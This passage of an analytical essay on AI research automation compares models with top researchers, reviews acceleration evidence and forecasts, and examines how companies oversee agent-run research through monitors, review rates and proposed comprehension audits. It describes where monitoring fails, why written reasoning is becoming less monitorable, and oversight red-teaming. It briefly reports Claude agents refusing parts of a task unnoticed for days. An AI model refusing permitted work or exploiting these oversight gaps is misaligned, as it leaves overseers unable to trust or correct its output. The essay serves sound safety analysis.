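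Research taste may matter little when experiments need little compute. Each method took half an hour on one chip, so an agent could try 150 of them in about 75 hours of chip time and needed only one to work. When an experiment occupies thousands of chips for a month, a company can run only a few, and choosing the right ones matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues had also made the main choices for the agents by picking the faults, the benchmarks and the definition of success. Within those limits, the agents stayed close to the literature, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique.

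OpenAI's researchers delegate very little of their high-level planning to AI models, which suggests that research taste is still mostly human. Habit or caution could also explain this, as well as the models' lack of ability. But researchers who are glad to delegate their coding would presumably delegate planning too if the models did it better than they do.

### A verdict for each kind of work

| Kind of work | Strongest human comparison | Verdict |
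|---|---|---|
| Coding and other tasks that a computer can score | Skilled professionals new to the project | Comparable on tasks of up to about a week, though unreliable; untested against the best programmers |
| Improving a score by repeated experiment | Experienced safety researchers without a chance to iterate | Models probably ahead when experiments are cheap |
| Proving a precisely stated theorem | The best mathematicians | Models ahead on some famous problems |
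| Ordinary research tasks inside an organization | Epoch AI's standard for its employees | Models behind |
| Choosing problems, designing evaluations, judging arguments | METR's researchers and human graders | Models behind, by a shrinking margin in evaluation design |

Premise 1 is therefore true of some parts of AI R&D but not of the whole job, because that includes deciding what to work on. Even the forecasters most impressed by recent progress don't dispute this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that an AI company will be able to do without human researchers at some point in 2027, which implies that it can't yet.

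## Whether models will pass the best researchers, and how soon

Premise 2 holds that models will pass the best researchers. The evidence on whether they will is much better than the evidence on when. Models will pass them if they keep improving at research and nothing stops them at the human level. Predicting a date also requires a rate of improvement, a scale for measuring it and an estimate of how far ahead the best researchers are.

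### Why models need not stop at the human level

A model first learns to predict text written by millions of people, so it can learn more than any one person knows. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and gets a reward for each success. If the reward depends on whether a proof is valid or a program runs faster, the model earns it whether or not any person could have done the same. The AI-written proofs about fluid flow and VP ≠ VNP show that models can surpass the best people where such a test exists.

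Human ability could limit models where people grade their work. If the graders can't tell an excellent research plan from a good one, the model gets no extra reward for writing the excellent one, so research taste is the skill most likely to stall near the human level. A company could instead carry out the plans and reward those that led to good results. Each reward would require an experiment, which would make training slow and expensive but wouldn't limit the model to the graders' ability.

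### What happened in chess and Go

Chess has the longest record of machines approaching and then passing the best humans. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, although the early ratings are unreliable. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. The best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Programs had taken 49 years to go from beginner level to a higher rating than the best human's.

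The later part of the climb has better records. The ratings in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* start in 1984 with a program at 1631, a little above the average player. From then until Rybka, programs gained about 58 points a year. At that pace, going from 2000, the level of a strong amateur, to Kasparov's rating would take about 15 years. Progress slowed only a little after Rybka. By July 2020 the best program had gained another 656 points, or about 47 a year, and was rated 3558. That rating implies it would score about 98 percent against a human rated 2882, the highest rating any person has reached. This comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

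Go programs took less time to get from strong amateur level to beating the best human than from beginner level to strong amateur. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best human in 2017, at least 30 years later. The program Zen reached the level of a strong amateur only around 2011, six years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Five months after that match, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

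People remained useful to chess programs for a while after the programs had passed them. In freestyle chess, players may consult computers freely. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005, according to the Chess.com blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later used a stronger program to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by programs alone. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that the teams had 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the stronger program's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the best performances by size of error, so even then their advantage depended on the measure. According to the Chess.com post, programs alone were ahead by the mid-2010s, which would mean that a human partner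 helped for about ten years after programs passed the world champion.

The writer Gwern Branwen drew a general rule from this: no useful partnership of human and machine will last more than ten years (posted on LessWrong by avturchin, 2018, in *Gwern about centaurs*). A commenter replied that we can learn little about other kinds of work from games with complete information and a limited set of moves.

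The objection is a good one for research. A chess program can quickly play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. A researcher has to decide what would count as a good result, may need weeks on thousands of chips to get it, and may not learn for years whether it mattered. So although chess and Go are good evidence that machines don't stall at the human level, we can't infer much from them about how long AI will take to reach that level in research. However, AI could improve faster at research than it did at chess, because AI models now do a growing share of the work of building better AI models, and chess programs did not write their successors.

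### Faster progress since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score on mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models is two to three times as steep.

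A trend made of two straight lines, the second steeper, suggests that a new way of training raised the pace once. If AI kept speeding up its own development, the curve should keep getting steeper. Several such curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. But the speedup in 2024 came before AI did much AI research, so it isn't evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

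Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Companies may also not have trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. If companies improve easily measured skills fastest, an index that consists mostly of those skills will exaggerate how quickly models are approaching the best researchers.

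### How AI can speed up its own development

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki, describes how recursive self-improvement could work. Only thousands of people do frontier AI R&D today. Once AI systems can do that work, a company can run many copies of them, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies help build better AI systems, which do more and better research, and the cycle repeats.

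This doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the amount of research labor, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is improving itself.

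Computing power is another limit, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments are equally important:

pace of research ∝ √(labor × computing power)

With a fixed supply of chips, twice the labor makes research only 1.41 times as fast. In the example where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second doubling would then take 12.7 months instead of 9, so progress would slow slightly. If the company also doubled its computing power, the second doubling would take 9 months. Whether the process speeds up can therefore depend on how many chips a company can buy.

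Some tasks also resist automation. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast, and the mix of tasks stays the same, all of the work together becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

When a is 0.9, the result never exceeds 10, however large k becomes, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed. GovAI says the feedback between AI and AI research might overcome both this limit and diminishing returns, but calls the evidence preliminary.

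### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

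METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the comparison behind this estimate, which is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI's help accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace, that help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

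This estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress on less well-defined work may not have sped up as much, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look larger than it was. Lewis's objection applies here too, because the main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of capability at every level.

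Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. It removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. The redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust METR on the point that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

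There are some reasons for that trust. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

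### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate software from computing power. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power, and the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is three times its earlier rate. Cotra puts the software speedup at a factor of about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty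 about the overall speedup and AI's part in it.

In the second step, the square-root formula implies that a company needs four to nine times as much labor to make software research two to three times as fast with the same chips. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labor multiplier today is about 10, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

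These steps greatly magnify any error in METR's estimate. If software and computing power used to contribute equally and AI caused all of the acceleration, the estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, implies only 3.2 times as much labor. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies anywhere from 1.4 to 23 times as much, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

A factor of 10 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own figures on automation. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in just over 90 percent of the work that Anthropic measured. If the remaining work used to fill a tenth of people's time and still takes as long as before, they could become ten times as productive only if Claude cut the time for everything else to zero. They might avoid this limit by shifting toward the work that Claude speeds up most.

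Other evidence from 2026 points to smaller gains, at least for earlier in the year. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagree with that conclusion. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. Anthropic's models have improved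 since then, but a factor of 10 by November would still be a remarkable change, and Cotra says the factor could be substantially higher or lower.

### The case for a slower path

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products each have their own speed limits. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized." They describe a future in which people and organizations stay in control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. They call this the median outcome and don't put probabilities on it.

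Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals and law firms but much weaker for AI R&D, because the people who develop a new model are also its first users and can start using it the day it works. At Anthropic, the share of this work that Claude leads rose steeply within months. Their objection to superintelligence also doesn't count against models passing the best people in one kind of work. They do not claim that AI progress will stop, so their disagreement with premise 2 is more about how fast models will pass the best researchers, and how much that will change, than about whether it will happen.

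A better reason to expect a slower path is that the skills models still lack are the hardest to train. In the earlier example of a five-step project, making the model perfect at every step except choosing the problem would raise its chance of success only from 48 to 50 percent, still well below the person's 59. Models could therefore improve rapidly on every benchmark of coding and mathematics without getting much closer to the best researchers on whole projects. But people would stay ahead only if choosing problems remained hard to train for a long time, and METR's latest results already show models improving at designing evaluations.

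### Forecasts from 2026

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) forecasts that AI models will match the best people on technical tests in October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put AI models and benchmarks on a common scale, and adds groups of people to that scale by treating each group as if it were another model. Experts with PhDs score 2.54 and top performers 4.53, while GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81. The forecast date is when a straight line through the best models' scores reaches the top performers' score.

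The interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about how good the top performers are. Their level is estimated from two results. A three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent on a set of hard competition problems, and a top player scored 90 percent on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. Neither task is research, and the Policy Lab says that its benchmarks don't measure whether models can replace experts in their jobs.

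The date also depends heavily on the pace of progress. On the straight line, models in October 2025 were 24 months from reaching the top performers. If progress on this scale doubled in speed then, as METR estimates it did at Anthropic on a related index, models would have reached that level around October 2026. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would reach it around March 2027.

AI progress has been faster than some cautious forecasts predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, though the bottom of its range is not. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the trend in METR's data, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would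 return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown would now have to come in 2027.

The dates in the boldest forecasts have not yet arrived. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI company to be able to do without human researchers sometime in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious in May, giving a 60 percent chance that recursive self-improvement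 would happen by the end of 2028.

The forecasters' agreement on 2027 and 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them read and comment on each other's work and much of their data comes from one company. Todd extrapolates from the share of work that Claude leads, which has risen steeply and may exaggerate how much Claude's abilities have changed. Models could well pass the best researchers at running experiments in 2027 but take years longer to pass them at choosing which experiments to run.

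## How people oversee AI research now, and what weakens as models improve

Agents already run many of the experiments at leading AI companies, and people have several chances to catch a fault before the company relies on a result. Some of these checks need a reviewer about as capable as the model. Others need only a person with enough time, or a reliable test. If premise 3 is right and people become less able to judge AI research, the checks that need a capable reviewer will weaken more than the others.

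### One experiment, from request to accepted result

A researcher might want to know whether a new filter that removes badly written documents from training data makes models better at mathematics. The researcher could leave an agent to design the experiment, run it and analyze the results.

The agent first plans to train one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare their scores on a mathematics test. The filter removes a third of the documents, so if both models train for equally long, the first goes through each remaining document 1.5 times as often, which could by itself change its score. An experienced researcher might notice this flaw in a few minutes. It is harder to judge whether the question is worth a week of computing time, or whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Checking a plan takes little time, but it needs a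 person whose judgment is about as good as the agent's. A reviewer can't easily tell whether a strange proposal from a much better researcher is wrong or clever.

Next, the agent writes 3,000 lines of code. Tests can quickly catch some faults, for example by confirming that no question from the mathematics test also appears in the training data. Other faults let the program run normally. If a training run crashes halfway and the code fills in the missing scores with an average, the report will look complete. Somebody has to read the code to find that fault, which takes ten hours at 300 lines an hour. The reader doesn't have to be as good a programmer as the model, because following code is usually easier than writing it. AI can also do some of the reading. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code for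 bugs and security flaws.

The agent also writes out its reasoning as it works. A reviewer might read there that the instructions left out a setting and the agent guessed it. This check takes time more than ability, as long as the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model does. But written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing." In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

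The agent then reports that the filtered model scored four points higher. Oversight at this stage depends mostly on having a reliable test. Someone can repeat the comparison with different random starting points and with questions the agent never saw. Deciding what the four points mean takes judgment, but just looking at the output catches many problems. Webull describes a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task. The people in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later.

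The last decision, and the hardest to undo, is whether to use the filter on the company's next large model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the company may never find a flaw that gets into a trained model, and that fixing one is expensive because the company has to train the model again. Whoever makes the decision must be able to judge the whole body of evidence about as well as the model can. The company can make this easier by trying the filter on a medium-sized model first, if it is willing to pay for the computing time.

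### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Checking can fail because there is too much work to read or because the work is too hard to understand. The two problems have different causes and remedies.

Suppose a reviewer can check four experiments a week and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones among them. If agents produce four experiments a week and one in ten is faulty, a faulty one gets through about every three months. If agents produce 40 a week, four are faulty, but the reviewer can still check only four experiments. About 3.7 faulty experiments then get through each week, 46 times as many as before. Even if the agents improve until only one experiment in 20 is faulty, about 1.8 faulty ones get through each week.

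In this example, oversight weakens because the model is fast, even though it never becomes more capable than the reviewer. This can therefore happen well before any crossover, and premise 3 can start to come true while premise 2 is still in doubt. Bodkin and colleagues expect that the amount of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is beyond what an expert can understand.

If reviewers have too many experiments to check, a company can hire more reviewers or run fewer experiments. With ten reviewers for the 40 weekly experiments, and one in ten experiments faulty as before, only 0.8 faulty experiments a week get through. But if the work becomes so difficult that reviewers recognize only 20 percent of the faults, however long they look, ten reviewers would let through 3.2 a week. The company would then need better ways of checking, such as supervision with the help of other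 AI.

Most of the evidence so far is about the volume of requests people have to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, gives later figures from an Anthropic announcement that also described a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97 percent of requests, and human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent.

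Most programmers who stop to think can see that a command will delete something important, so approving one looks like a failure of attention. If both figures describe the same people, they rejected dangerous commands over four times as often as requests in general, so they weren't approving everything blindly, but they still let through about six dangerous commands in seven. The automated check did far better on this narrow task, so keeping a person in the process is not always the safer choice.

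Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, recalled that people were still reading it one or one and a half generations of models ago. These are two people's impressions, but they fit Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

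People can still understand most of what models produce when they take the time. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said in January 2026 that alignment is still done "on easy mode" because people can read the models' output and see whether it is good. The computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a partial exception, but few claims in AI R&D can be checked as reliably.

Too much volume can also reduce people's understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automated systems wears down the skills overseers need, and that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading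 code and finding bugs, and on average were not significantly faster. The participants were learning something new, so experts may lose less. But a researcher who goes two years without reading training code will probably get worse at it, and a company that later decides to check more carefully may find that its staff have lost the skills to do so.

### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as

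oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff and tools it could use. A company might have all of these and still skip checks to save time or money.

Nobody can quantify this gap, because people disagree about how much oversight AI research needs. Chan and colleagues therefore examine only what affects its size, and find that automation can either widen or narrow it.

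| Aspect of the work | How automation can narrow the gap | How automation can widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | People who no longer write code have more time to check it | The company employs fewer researchers, or has them push capabilities forward instead |
| Records | Agents leave detailed logs of their work | The results depend on ideas that people find hard to follow |
| Errors | More capable systems make fewer | AI systems make more errors than people, or errors that are harder to notice |
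| Knowledge | AI helps to build better tools for oversight | People lose their detailed knowledge of the code |
| Pace | Automated checks can run all the time | More work needs checking each week, and each decision has larger consequences |

AI agents are in some ways much easier to oversee than human researchers. A company can record everything an agent does and monitor it continuously, which employees would not accept. When a human researcher makes a mistake in an experiment, there is often no record of what they were thinking.

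But most of these advantages depend on a company's choices, while some of the disadvantages come with automation regardless. Faster agents produce more work to check, and the time they save goes into checking only if managers decide it should. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to use that time on the next model instead. Better tools can help people check more work, but they help less with results that no one in the company can understand.

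Chan and colleagues propose several ways to measure which effects are stronger. Companies could track how researchers divide their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. They could also record how serious each known defect was, who or what had reviewed it, and how long it took to find. The defect record comes closest to measuring how well oversight works, but its results arrive late and omit defects that nobody has found yet.

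### How Anthropic oversees its agents

Anthropic published figures on how much research Claude leads, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that people give more and more work to agents, which pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents. One short instruction can therefore set off a lot of work that the person who wrote it never sees.

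One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks an agent's actions before they take effect and can block or change them. According to IT之家, Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which this system had blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to over 20,000 blocked actions in a month. Another system examines work that agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

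These numbers don't include what the monitors miss, so the block rate could be low because agents rarely try anything dangerous or because the monitors rarely detect it. Chan and colleagues suggest investigating this through "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to interfere with the company's research and checks whether the usual monitoring detects it.

The people who read the 50 transcripts also depend on the AI that ranks them. If it gives a low rank to a transcript with a serious fault, nobody reads that transcript. Choosing the transcripts at random would avoid this dependence but would usually miss rare faults. If one transcript in a thousand contained a serious fault, a random 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of including one.

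Anthropic's figures measure whether agents do something they shouldn't on the company's systems, not whether their research is sound. An agent could follow every rule and still run the badly planned filter experiment. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of the measures published by Anthropic or OpenAI shows whether staff understand the research, and that neither company has named a value at which it would limit automation. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and monitor these measures.

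### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test people's understanding directly. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, and if those people can't explain it, work on it stops.

The auditors choose what to examine, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a change in how the company trains models, or a new dataset. They call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of it AI did. Between them, these people must be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work.

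The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last 90 minutes. The contributors can use AI to find and display their work but not to analyze it or to answer for them. The auditors give short notice, so that nobody can learn the material just for the meeting, and they look for evidence that the contributors understood the work when they approved it. They expect a different depth of understanding for different aspects of the work, in three tiers:

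| Tier | What it covers | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the research process | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for important choices |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and appropriate care |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behavior | No more than the AI industry in general understands |

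Without the lowest tier, nobody could pass, because no one can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge means a failure. The contributors must then pause development until they can show that they understand the work. Until then, the company must also pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review, so that people are more willing to answer honestly.

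Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable generated and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that tries out many training settings and automatically passes on the best resulting model. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program leaves out runs that stop early. A colleague then reads the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores for those runs with the median of the completed runs. The program could therefore have chosen a model from a failed run, and nobody knows whether it has. The team gets a failing grade, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the usual measures looked good.

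The other case is more debatable. An engineer sees a strange six-point swing on a benchmark, reruns it, gets a normal score and reports that one. The engineer never finds the cause and can't justify discarding the first result. The team still passes the audit because it understands what it did, and Bodkin and colleagues class the mistake as an error of scientific judgment. This keeps the audit focused on understanding. But choosing between two results without a good reason is a serious fault in research, and a company could pass all its audits and still have many such faults.

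Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Finding every failure is much harder. If a company had 200 contributions in three months and 50 would fail, 17 audits would find about four. The audits would therefore mainly provide an early warning and give researchers a reason to keep up with their agents, in case their work is chosen for an audit.

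No frontier company has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is a small amount of time for a frontier company, but if everyone passed, it might be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

### Human review in open-source projects

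To see whether human review is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that other people can review and comment on.

By the last quarter, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. People consistently reviewed around 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was usually about eight points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting projects by their number of active contributors removes this difference.

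In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code on pull requests without signs of AI use. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on such pull requests and 1.4 on those with signs of AI use.

Much of that decline comes from longer pull requests. By the study's monthly figures, the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Pull requests with signs of AI averaged about 770 lines and also got 1.1 comments. Reviewers seem to give each change similar attention regardless of its length, as one would expect if they were running out of time. This doesn't suggest that they had stopped understanding the code. Fewer comments per line might also mean that the code had fewer faults or more of it was routine.

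The decline was steepest among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The share of their work that a person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20 percent in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout the study, that share was still 44 percent in June, so part of the decline comes from a change in which projects the study covers. Frontier companies may also review their code quite differently. The data are good evidence that people review a smaller share of work as output grows, but they can't show how well people at OpenAI or Anthropic understand their own research.

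### Relying on work that nobody can reconstruct

Experts often rely on work they couldn't reconstruct. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they haven't checked, and few programmers could explain how a compiler turns their code into instructions for a chip. Chan and colleagues compare the way automation might help with oversight to programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. If a researcher can trust a compiler, it may seem unreasonable to stop a project because nobody can explain a program an AI wrote.

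The audits already allow for some of this. Different people can understand different aspects, and nobody has to explain something that no one in the field can explain. There is also good reason to trust a compiler, though Chan and colleagues mention that compilers have rare bugs that can cause subtle problems. Thousands of people use it, many of them would notice if it went wrong, and it has a long record. But the code for the filter experiment might run only once, and perhaps nobody but the agent that wrote it has read it. The model behind the agent may be only a few months old, so its record is short.

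The objection is stronger where a reliable test exists. A mathematician can reasonably accept a computer-checked proof without following each step if they understand what the theorem states and have good reason to trust the checker, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. Similarly, a researcher could reasonably approve the filter experiment without reading every line of code if they can explain how the comparison works, why it is fair, and what result would have shown that the filter was useless. For work like this, auditors could reasonably demand a deep understanding of the tests and less knowledge of the code.

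This gets harder as models improve. An agent might find a training method that beats every alternative it is tested against, even though no one can explain why its parts work together. Under the proposed rules, a team fails if it can't justify important design decisions, and "the agent tried 150 methods and this one won" may not be enough justification. The company would then have to give up the method, wait until somebody understands it, or lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues recognize that competition could push companies to weaken the audits, and they think the strongest protection is rules that bind all competing companies.

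## Whether weaker overseers can supervise a stronger system

Premise 3 would be much less worrying if people could reliably supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are. People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A patient can tell whether a treatment stopped the pain without knowing any medicine, and a chess beginner can recognize a grandmaster's checkmate. Scalable oversight is an attempt to make this possible for work whose quality is harder to see.

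### Why checking can be easier than producing

For more than four decades, nobody could find a proof that VP ≠ VNP, yet a computer can check the AI-written proofs step by step. A false step fails the check no matter how clever the prover is.

Suppose an AI system proposes a line of research and reports that the resulting training method will keep the next model honest, based on honesty tests on existing models. Somebody has to judge whether those tests measure honesty and whether the results will hold for a more capable model. Nobody can safely run the direct test, which would be to give the new model a chance to do serious harm and see what it does.

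*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy." Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. It is hard to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether there is one in a picture. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Alignment researchers might not be corrected in time, since the first sign that they had wrongly judged a model safe could be the harm it does.

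### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

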